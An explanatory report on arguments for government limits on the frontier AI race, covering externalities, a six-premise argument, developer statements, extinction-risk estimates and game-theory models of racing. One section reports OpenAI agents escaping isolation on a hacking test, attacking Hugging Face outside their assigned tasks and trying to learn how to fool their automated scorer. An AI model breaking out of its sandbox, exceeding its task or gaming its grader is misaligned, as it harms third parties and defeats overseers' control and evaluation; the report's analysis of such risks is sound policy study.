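# Government limits on the AI development race as protection for people outside it

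## What is the argument for government limits on the AI race?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are among the few frontier developers, companies whose artificial intelligence (AI) systems are at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Some of the people who run these companies, and many who work for them, fear that more capable systems could cause a catastrophe. Someone might use such a system to make a biological weapon, or the system might act against its makers' intentions in a way that nobody can stop. Most of the people who would die have never worked for an AI company, and nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk. Advocates of government limits on the AI race argue that a state should therefore make the companies slow down, because nobody else can.

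In an AI race, each developer goes faster than it would choose to if its rivals were also bound to go slower. The race becomes a public problem when people outside it are harmed as well. The companies in a race would all like a truce, but that alone gives a government no reason to arrange one. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the example of a price war, which is bad for the companies in it and mostly good for their customers. Antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to end such competition.

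### External costs and Pigou's remedy

Pollution is the textbook example of an external cost, or externality, which is harm that falls on people who are not party to the decision causing it. Suppose a dye factory can dispose of a tonne of waste properly for $100 or dump it in the river for free, and each tonne dumped kills $300 worth of a village's fish. The owner dumps the waste and saves $100, but the village loses $300, so together they are $200 worse off than if the factory had disposed of it properly. Even a conscientious owner may be under pressure to dump, because a factory that pays for proper disposal may lose orders to one that doesn't.

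The British economist Arthur Pigou gave the standard remedy in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). The government taxes the activity by the amount of harm it does to others. If the tax is $300 a tonne, the owner will pay $100 for proper disposal instead. The tax makes the owner internalise the cost, or take into account a harm that would otherwise fall on others. It still allows dye-making and some pollution. If proper disposal cost $400, the owner would dump the waste and pay the tax, and on these figures that would be the better outcome.

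The same reasoning carries over to risks. Suppose that going faster for a year brings a developer a gain *g* and raises the probability of a catastrophe by *p*. Write *L* for what the developer would lose in the catastrophe, *H* for what everyone else would lose, and *b* for the good that faster progress does for outsiders, such as earlier medicines. A developer that looks only to its own interest goes faster whenever

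*g* > *p* × *L*,

while going faster is worthwhile for everyone taken together only if

*g* + *b* > *p* × (*L* + *H*).

When the harm *H* is enormous and the external benefit *b* is not, many decisions pass the first test and fail the second. A government should still count *b*, because looking only at the harm would lead it to slow AI development too much.

AI differs from the river case in three ways. Nobody can measure *p* the way an inspector can weigh waste. No company could pay for mass death as a dye works can pay for dead fish. A catastrophe large enough to kill everyone would also kill the developers. Askell and colleagues note that harm to a company or its own customers is not, strictly speaking, external, though the company may still give it too little weight.

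Governments could limit how fast developers advance AI or regulate only how they do it. A safety rule requires testing, audits or safeguards, but a company that meets the requirements may move as fast as it likes. Pacing means advancing capabilities no faster than safety research and oversight can keep up, and it may include pauses. A common rule is a speed limit that applies to every developer at once. Under unilateral restraint, one developer slows down while its rivals remain free to choose their speed.

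### The six premises

Set out step by step, the argument for a common rule made by a state runs as follows.

1. **Frontier development puts outsiders' lives at risk.** The probability need not be high, since even a small chance of mass death is a large expected harm.
2. **Developers count only a small part of that risk.** Their own possible losses weigh with them when they choose a speed, and the far greater losses of everyone else weigh much less.
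3. **Unilateral restraint is costly and achieves little.** A company that slows down alone gives up customers, staff and investment, and its rivals reach the dangerous capabilities at about the same date anyway.
4. **Private agreements, liability and insurance do not close the gap.** If contracts between developers, or the prospect of lawsuits and premiums, could make them count the full risk, nobody would need a limit from the state.
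5. **Slowing down reduces the danger by more than it costs.** Extra time must go into something that makes AI safer, and the gain must exceed the value of the delayed benefits.
6. **A state can bind all developers without doing worse harm itself.** The state must be able to reach the developers, including those abroad, and must not abuse the power or hand it to the companies it is meant to restrain.

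Premises 1 and 2 together imply that developers go faster than is good for everyone. Premises 3 and 4 rule out the remedies that need no government. Premise 5 is that slowing down is the right remedy, and premise 6 is that the state can carry it out tolerably well. Rejecting different premises leads to different conclusions. Someone who rejects premise 4 should look to courts and contracts. Someone who rejects premise 5 may still want safety rules, because audits and safeguards can lower the risk at any given speed. If only premise 6 is false, developers are still going too fast, but government can't supply the remedy, and there may be none.

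### Early versions of the idea

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that *AI and Society* published in 2016, describes several teams competing to build the first true AI, each able to move faster by taking fewer precautions. If skimping on precautions speeds them up enough, the teams end up facing more risk than they would if all of them took full precautions. Adding teams or increasing the enmity between them usually raises the risk further.

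This model counts only the teams' own gains and losses, not those of outsiders. It therefore supports premise 3, the weakness of acting alone, but has no bearing on premise 2. Armstrong and colleagues suggested trust between nations and groups, joint projects and mergers of teams as remedies, and mentioned regulation only once, in passing, at the end.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, extended the argument to people outside the race. They asked why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, do not compete by dropping safety tests. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and customers had already made drug companies pay for more of the harm they do. All three pressures looked weaker in AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is. The harm may fall on third parties, or on future generations who cannot penalise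 anyone. The damage from a large enough disaster would exceed what any company or insurer could pay.

That is most of premise 2 and much of premise 4, but Askell and colleagues did not go on to argue for government limits on speed. They focused on ways for companies to cooperate, and they gave reasons to be wary of state regulation, because regulators would need a detailed grasp of the technology, companies can move abroad, and badly designed rules can increase the risk to the public. They also left open whether AI development would become a harmful race, since much depends on how valuable it is to be first. They wanted companies to agree on a minimum investment in safety, above which the companies could compete freely on research.

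Proposals to slow AI became widely known in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments. Three years later, people inside AI companies were calling for a slower pace.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By 28 July it had 1,134 signatories, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the total soon rose to 1,171. Nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 signed anonymously, according to a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day. The named signatories include Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind; and Dario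 Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic.

The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, with AI systems building better AI systems. They wrote that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that society might need the option to gain time. They asked the US government to back international work on the tools, both for engineers and for regulators, that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". One such tool would be verification, a way to check that a developer or state is keeping to a limit it has accepted.

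The signatories asked only for the means to slow down, not for a pause, a speed limit or a law. They left open whether and when anyone should use those means. Signing therefore commits a person to the view that slowing down might one day be worth the drawbacks, but not to premise 5 as it stands.

On premise 3, the signatories wrote that each company and each country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration, which is a weaker claim than that none of them can. In personal comments beneath the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally, while John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government becomes involved. Christian Ryan, who works at Anthropic and signed as a foreign national, called an effort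 with US support "existential". Ryan's comment raises a difficulty with premise 6, because the US government answers to American voters and most of the people at risk live elsewhere.

The statement is most useful as evidence of the competitive pressure that the signatories feel at work, and much less useful on whether governments would use the tools well, because AI researchers have no special knowledge of that subject.

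OpenAI had taken a similar position as a company. It argued in *a blueprint for a federal framework*, in June 2026, that decisions about the pace of AI should be made through democratic processes, not by "any one lab, company, or special interest group". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes another OpenAI statement that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it.

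### Amodei's essay

The fullest case for limits by the head of an AI developer is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September. Amodei had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Two developments changed his mind about slowing down.

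One was speed. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to. They also tried to break into the system that graded their performance.

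The damage was minimal. Amodei worries about a swarm with the same disregard for instructions but greater abilities, which he thinks could exist within 6 to 12 months. It might take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, with worse to follow as AI grows more powerful. This is limited support for premise 1. The incident shows that agents can do harm their makers did not intend, and Amodei reports milder cases at other companies, including his own, but the claim that such harm could escalate to mass death is a forecast.

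Amodei's plan has three parts. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that anyone can verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first part without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei has since noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence urges the whole industry to take similar steps. But embedded evaluators don't slow development by themselves. All the limits on speed are in the second and third parts, where Anthropic depends on others. Amodei writes that some of the coordination is legally difficult and will need government support.

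Amodei ranks international agreements by difficulty, as described in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He considers a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. Joint testing of models before release would be harder to get, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He likens such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side with its deterrent.

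He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take adequate time to make each model safe and that outsiders confirm they have done so, not that companies stop training models. On premise 5, he argues that an extra year or two spent studying today's far more revealing models could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. He also recognizes that delay can do harm. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

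Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on one Saturday. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, also promised to bring in embedded evaluators. He welcomed a federal framework but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. If he is right, premise 4 is less secure than Amodei's plan implies. But the endorsements are not binding, and ABC News listed competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Donald Trump among the obstacles to turning them into a slowdown. The endorsers also had their own interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

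On 30 November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The outline has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The first three are safety rules and the last two limit speed. Amodei argues that liability is not enough to ensure safety and asks for regulation as well, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

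Others who want government limits think the speed limit Amodei suggests does far too little. It is a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a significantly more capable model may help to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the waiting period as a first step but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that. Lifland would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal, resuming only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

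## How much of the risk do developers leave out of account?

If AI killed everyone, about 8.2 billion people would die, and a frontier developer would lose its whole business. According to premise 2, developers weigh their own losses and give little weight to everyone else's. An example with round numbers shows roughly how much they would then be ignoring.

### A worked example

Suppose a company can go faster for a year by taking a 1% risk of human extinction. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is 82 million expected deaths. At $1 million a life, the expected loss is $82 trillion. If the company is worth $1.75 trillion, its own expected loss is 1% of that, or $17.5 billion. Everyone else's expected loss is about 4,700 times as large.

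These figures are only illustrative. A value of $1 million per life is low for the United States, where government departments have used values above $10 million, and high for countries that can't afford to spend nearly that much to save a life. The table varies both the risk and the value of a life.

| Risk of extinction | Company's expected loss | Others' loss at $100,000 a life | Others' loss at $1 million a life | Others' loss at $10 million a life |
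|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $175 million | $82 billion | $820 billion | $8.2 trillion |
| 1% | $17.5 billion | $8.2 trillion | $82 trillion | $820 trillion |
| 10% | $175 billion | $82 trillion | $820 trillion | $8,200 trillion |
| Others' loss per dollar of the company's | | $469 | $4,686 | $46,857 |

The ratio in the bottom row depends on the value of a life but not on the risk, because a tenfold larger risk multiplies both losses by ten. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% and someone who puts it at 10% should therefore agree on how small a share of the harm falls on the company.

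The size of the risk matters for whether the company should go ahead. Suppose the faster year would earn it $50 billion. If the company looks only at its own value, it will accept any risk below about 2.9%. If it counted everyone's losses at $1 million a life, and its speed didn't benefit outsiders, it would accept only risks below about 1 in 160,000. If the faster year also saved ten million lives through earlier medicines, worth $10 trillion at the same value per life, the acceptable risk would rise to about 1 in 800, still far below 2.9%.

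With some imagination, one could use this kind of reasoning to condemn almost any new technology. When the possible loss is so large, even a tiny probability is enough to condemn an action, and nobody can tell a risk of one in ten thousand from one in a million. Anyone defending Premise 1 therefore needs some reason to think that the risk from AI is appreciable and not merely conceivable.

### Estimates of the risk

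People who work on AI disagree widely about how dangerous it is. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) collected their estimates of "p(doom)", the industry's shorthand for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put it at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, at 10% to 20%. Amodei has given 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome. Yann LeCun, another founder, thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

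Some recent warnings concern the next decade or sooner. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote that AI could kill all humans, and he personally put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

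In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these answers with those of an audience at a Harvard event about existential risk, who gave a mean of 50.5% on a slightly different version of the question before the event began. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most, so the result mainly shows how much the estimates depend on who is asked.

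A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), surveyed 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which a panel answers successive rounds of questions. According to Scribner, the experts estimated a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 if developers carry on as they are. They put the chance of catastrophic harm from false information at 12.8%, so they clearly counted some harms short of extinction as catastrophic.

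The meaning of "doom" varies just as much. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its potential. An existential catastrophe might leave billions of people alive under the permanent control of an AI system or a dictator. A p(doom) of 20% is therefore not necessarily a 20% chance that everyone dies, and using it directly in the worked example would be a mistake.

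None of these figures comes from a record of past cases, because there are none. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number "is really just making a wild guess". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a percentage sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. That is a good reason not to rely on any one number, but it doesn't show that the risk is tiny, which would also need evidence.

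These estimates also cover the whole risk from AI, but the worked example needs only the part that one company adds by going faster. Suppose the whole risk is 5%, the median in the 2023 survey, and one company's faster year accounts for a hundredth of it. The added risk is then 1 in 2,000. By the earlier calculation, going faster is a bad idea if it doesn't benefit outsiders and a good idea if it saves ten million lives. The company would go ahead in either case, because its own expected loss is less than $1 billion. Modest estimates are therefore enough to support premise 1, but not to determine whether developers are going too fast.

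### Harms that the developer would survive

Premise 2 is easiest to defend for harms that the developer would survive. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) discusses these under the heading of market failures. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and national governments nominated most of its advisory panel. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread across many people, come late or are hard to trace to their source, and that many of the potential harms of AI fall on third parties. Their example is an AI system that makes sexual images of people without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not counted in the cost of developing the system.

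Competition makes this worse, both among companies and among governments, which may also have to choose between speed and safety if they regard AI as strategically important. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well these work in the long run. They also think it is unclear whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI. All this supports premise 2 only tentatively, because they write that market dynamics "may" separate companies' incentives from what is best for society and don't estimate by how much. Their task was to assess evidence, and they recommend no policies.

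An anonymous expert in the Delphi study applied the same reasoning to extinction, calling the risk "a dangerous externality". The expert added that each developer's recklessness also endangers the other developers' staff.

OpenAI's agents harmed an outside company when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, an incident that helped change Amodei's mind. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the records.

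On 8 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them began to look for ways to cheat. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face that started on 11 July, even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

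Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the credentials used by the company's services. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but it had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. It also advised users to change their access tokens and reported the attack to law enforcement. According to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), the agents broke into accounts on four online services in all.

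OpenAI knew nothing about the attack on Hugging Face for about a week. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

This was an externality in the textbook sense, since Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's test and had to clean up after it. But the harm was small, and nobody died. OpenAI also bore some of the consequences. It shut away the prototype that had led the attack and tightened its monitoring, and lawsuits followed. The episode reflects ignorance at least as much as indifference, because a company can't weigh a harm it hasn't noticed. METR's account also contains no evidence that competition was to blame, though its brief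 covered what the agents did in one week, not why OpenAI had watched them so poorly. The records were so long that METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

### If the developers would die too

Extinction differs from a break-in or a polluted river because it would also kill the developers who caused it, and no profit could make up for that. On this view, a rational, well-informed developer has no reason to race towards a catastrophe. If developers are going too fast, they must be misjudging the danger, and the remedy is better knowledge of what AI will do, not a tax or a limit on the pace of development.

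The objection is partly right. The worked example counts only the value of the company, but the people who run it surely care more about their own lives. Few of them would continue for the money at a 50% risk of extinction, but it is less clear that they would stop at 1%. The founder of an AI company and a farmer in Kenya would face the same chance of death, but the founder might gain enormous wealth and influence while the farmer gained somewhat better medicine. People take dangerous jobs for much smaller rewards than the founder's, so the founder could rationally accept a risk that the farmer would refuse.

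Competition weakens the objection further. In a model that first circulated in December 2025, Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows how two rational players can race even when both expect to lose by it. The players are rival states, each able to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. The state that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Deployment costs the leader *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and yields a prize *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise it brings ruin, which costs each state *D*. The expected payoffs are

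leader: (1 − *S*) × *π* × *V* − (1 − *π*) × *D* − *I*

follower: *S* × *π* × *V* − (1 − *π*) × *D*.

The expected cost of ruin, (1 − *π*) × *D*, is in both lines because ruin strikes the follower whether or not it took part. A state that is deciding whether to go first compares the two lines. When it subtracts one from the other, the cost of ruin drops out:

leader − follower = (1 − 2*S*) × *π* × *V* − *I*.

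A developer does better by leading than by following as long as this difference is positive, however large *D* is. Suppose the prize is 50, deployment costs 10, the system is 90% likely to be safe, and the follower gets no share of the prize.

| Cost of ruin to each state | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy first | Neither deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −65 | −100 | 0 |
| 10,000 | −965 | −1,000 | 0 |

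Going first is better by 35 in both rows, so each state tries to go first, though both would do better if neither deployed. When ruin means a loss of 1,000, the states race for any prize above about 11, but deployment is worth the risk to the leader only if the prize exceeds 122. Tan calls the range between 11 and 122 the "suicide region". When ruin means a loss of 10,000, the region runs from 11 to 1,122. A state in this position takes its own destruction into account but believes that it would run the same risk by holding back.

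Tan's result depends mostly on the assumption that if one state holds back, the other deploys just as soon and no more safely. But a rival without competition might take longer over safety. If that raised the chance of a safe system from 90% to 94%, the follower's expected loss in the first row would fall from 100 to 60, and holding back would beat going first, which loses 65. The size of the loss from ruin would also matter again, with a larger loss favoring restraint. When that loss is 10,000, an improvement in safety of less than half a percentage point is enough to make restraint the better choice.

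The winner must also take nearly everything. If the follower got 40% of the prize in the example, following would be slightly better than leading. Tan assumes the follower gets almost nothing, which is more plausible for states that fear military domination than for companies. Even if commercial leadership is worth a lot, the runner-up can still have a large business. Tan says the harm from ruin would still drop out of the calculation with more than two players, but leaves for later work the case where some would suffer more from ruin than others.

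Tan also discusses a more hopeful model from the research organisation RAND (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), in which two rivals can settle into stable cooperation once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. According to Tan, the results differ because the RAND model concerns a choice made before the race starts, whereas the suicide region arises once the rival is already speeding up. If so, the two models are compatible, and much depends on whether each player still thinks the other might stop.

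The suicide region is an answer to the objection that shared danger would prevent a race. It does not measure the harm to outsiders, because the model does not include them. Tan's benchmark for what is best for society adds up only the two states' losses. Even if both governments counted all their own citizens, they would leave out most of humanity.

Tan predicts that a limited disaster will not slow a race by itself, because it only makes the players raise their estimate of *D*, which drops out. The response to the Hugging Face attack fits this prediction fairly well, since even Amodei wants limits on speed to apply to his rivals too.

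### Disagreement about the risk

In the basic model, rivals agree about how dangerous AI is. Disagreement about the danger is a separate cause of racing, and it would remain even if every developer cared about outsiders as much as about itself.

Each developer may believe that it is the safest. Suppose a state thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%. It would then believe that going first cuts the chance of ruin by 10 percentage points. If ruin means a loss of 1,000, that reduction is worth 100 and raises the advantage of leading from 35 to 135. Tan calls the extra 100 the "saviour premium". It grows with the loss from ruin, so the players who most fear a catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan finds this reasoning in the public positions of Amodei, Musk and Altman, who can't all be right that they are the safest.

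A second problem arises when several developers could each take a dangerous step and it takes only one to cause the harm. Suppose ten developers all want what is best for humanity, and nine correctly judge that the step is too risky. The tenth underestimates the danger and goes ahead. The philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in 2016. Estimates of the risk from AI vary so widely that at least one developer will nearly always underestimate it and go ahead.

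Career choice may add to developers' optimism, since people who think AI will probably kill everyone have a good reason not to build it. Anthropic's head of alignment science gave his September warning after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. But the head of alignment stayed in his job, so fear of extinction doesn't drive everyone out.

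Some developers may count the harm to outsiders in full and still go too fast, because they underestimate its probability or trust their rivals too little. Premise 2 does not describe these developers well. Better evidence could slow down a developer that has underestimated the danger. It would have much less effect on one that knows the danger and leaves other people to bear most of it, or on one that expects its rivals to go ahead regardless.

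## Why does slowing down alone achieve so little?

A developer that slows down alone reduces the danger from its own systems but not from anyone else's, and it makes the market easier for its rivals to win. According to premise 3, unilateral restraint therefore requires a large sacrifice and achieves little. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) tries to quantify both effects by comparing three developers in a race with the same three under a common rule. The numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk, but they show how the incentives interact.

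### Gan's model

The model covers the period in which AI takes over AI research, from when it can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer's computing power doubles every six months. The developer decides only what share of it to spend on making its AI more capable, and keeps that share fixed throughout. Safety research gets a fixed 5% and customers get the rest. If all three developers spend half their computing power on capability research, the period lasts 18 months.

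Progress accelerates as AI gets better at research, so the second half of it happens in about the last three months. Cutting the research share from 50% to 25% delays the end by only four months, because a slower developer reaches the later stages with more compute.

A catastrophe, such as a loss of control over AI, may occur at any time. The hazard is the monthly rate at which this happens, given that it has not happened yet. Part of the hazard comes from using a model of a given capability, and the risk from this part accumulates every month. The rest comes from training more capable models whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capabilities advance. Safety research lowers both parts, and a year of it cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been.

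The cumulative hazard *H* is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). At full speed *H* is about 1.39, so the probability is 75%. The "value of a month", *V*, is how much one more month of delay lowers *H*. A value of 1% means that the month lowers *H* by 0.01.

A catastrophe at any developer ruins all of them. If there is none, each developer keeps its basic business, worth *B*, and one of them also wins a prize, *Π*, for leading the market. Finishing early improves a developer's chance of winning but does not guarantee it. A developer that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level. Each developer maximises

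probability of no catastrophe × discount for waiting × (*Π* × chance of winning + *B*).

Slowing down raises the first factor and lowers the other two.

### The hurdle for one more month of delay

How large *V* must be before a racing developer will accept another month of delay depends on four quantities. *N* is the number of developers, and *r* is the discount rate, the fraction of its value that a payoff loses when it comes a month later. *κ* is the strength of the contest, and each month's lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^*κ*. *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value, *Π* / (*Π* + *NB*). (Tan used *π* for the probability that a system is safe.) Gan's baseline has *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and a prize worth 3*B*, so *π* = 0.5.

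1. If all the developers waited a month, the cumulative hazard would fall by *V*. When only one waits, it falls by *V*/*N*, because the other developers' systems are as dangerous as before. The waiting developer's expected payoff therefore rises by a fraction *V*/*N*.
2. Waiting costs the developer *r* because its payoff comes later. It also lowers the developer's chance of winning by *κ* × (1/*N*) × (1 − 1/*N*), or about 1.7 percentage points. The prize is worth 1.5 times what each developer can expect to have at the end, so this is a loss of 2.5%. In symbols, the loss is *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*.
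3. The developer waits if the gain is at least as large as the two costs together. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

With the baseline numbers, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25% a month, which Gan rounds to 8.3%.

Under a common rule, all the developers wait together, so the hazard falls by the whole of *V* and none of them loses ground to a rival. The only downside is *r*, and the hurdle is 0.25%. A month of delay that cut the cumulative hazard by 5% would be well worth it for the three developers together, but each would reject it if acting alone.

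### Racing, a common rule and lone restraint

In the baseline, a month of delay is worth more when developers are going fast. They slow down until another month would be worth less than their hurdle, so they go slower if the hurdle is lower.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
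| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The second row shows the common rule that gives the developers the highest combined payoff. This rule nearly halts capability research, but the period still ends because compute grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months, so even a tiny share of it becomes enough for a lot of research.

Gan then supposes that only one developer adopts the common rule's pace, while the other two act in their own interest. With one fewer competitor to beat, the two rivals cut their research from 50% to 35% of compute. By Gan's formula, they then finish after about 20 months instead of 18. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. Most of that fall comes from the restrained developer's own systems, since the probability would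 have fallen to about 61% even if its rivals had not reacted.

Milder restraint by one developer achieves only a slightly larger share of what a rule for all three would. A developer that cuts its research to 10% of compute lowers the probability to 68%, while a rule holding all three to 10% would lower it to 52%, so acting alone achieves 30% of the rule's reduction. If the prize were smaller relative to the developers' basic businesses, rivals would respond to one developer's slight slowdown by speeding up rather than easing off.

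The next table applies Gan's payoff formula to these results and shows who gains and who loses. It sets each developer's expected payoff in the race at 100.

| | Developer that slows down | Each of the other two | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 100 | 100 | 75% |
| One slows down alone | about 80 | about 210 | 57% |
| Common rule | about 330 | about 330 | 6% |

The developer that slows down alone loses a fifth of its expected payoff, because its chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1%. Its rivals' payoffs more than double, because they are more likely to survive and now compete only with each other. All three would be far better off under the common rule, even if they cared about nobody else.

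But an 18-point fall in the probability of catastrophe is enormous. A developer that gave much weight to outsiders' lives would accept the loss and slow down, even though its rivals would get most of the financial benefit. Premise 3 is therefore too strong if it means that slowing down alone is futile. Gan's model supports the weaker claim that slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule, and that a self-interested developer won't slow down alone.

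### The contest and the external cost

The racing hurdle of 8.25% is 8 percentage points above the common rule's. The contest for the prize adds 7.5 of those points, and the external cost adds the other 0.5, because each developer counts only the third of the added hazard that corresponds to its own stake. The two causes strengthen each other, so the external cost matters more than one would think from these figures.

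If a lottery awarded the prize, speed would no longer help anyone win it. The hurdle would drop to 0.75% and the probability of catastrophe to 12%. The common rule would reduce that probability to 6%, so removing the contest would close 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule.

If the contest stays but each developer has to count all of the hazard that its own research adds, the hurdle drops to 2.75% and the probability to 33%. Ending the contest afterwards closes only the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the gap. The order matters because a developer that counts a third of the hazard acts as if every reward for speed, including the prize, were three times as large. Averaging over the two orders, Gan attributes 65% of the gap to the contest, though dealing with either cause alone would still remove most of the danger.

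The model counts the harm each developer does to the others but leaves out everyone else, so Gan's common rule is best for the industry and not necessarily for the world. Counting the lives of outsiders would make the best rule stricter, while counting what customers gain from having better AI sooner would make it looser.

Adding developers speeds up the race. With two developers, research takes 11% of compute and the probability of catastrophe is 53%. With four or five, research takes all the compute not used for safety, and the probability is 81%. Using a different model, Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors also found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

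### How much depends on the assumptions

The main inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The example has three companies, an 18-month period and a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed. Gan assumed that racing developers would use half their compute for capability research and then chose the value of *κ* that would make them do so. The model therefore shows only how strong the contest would have to be to explain a race at that speed if the danger were that great, and can't show that the contest is strong.

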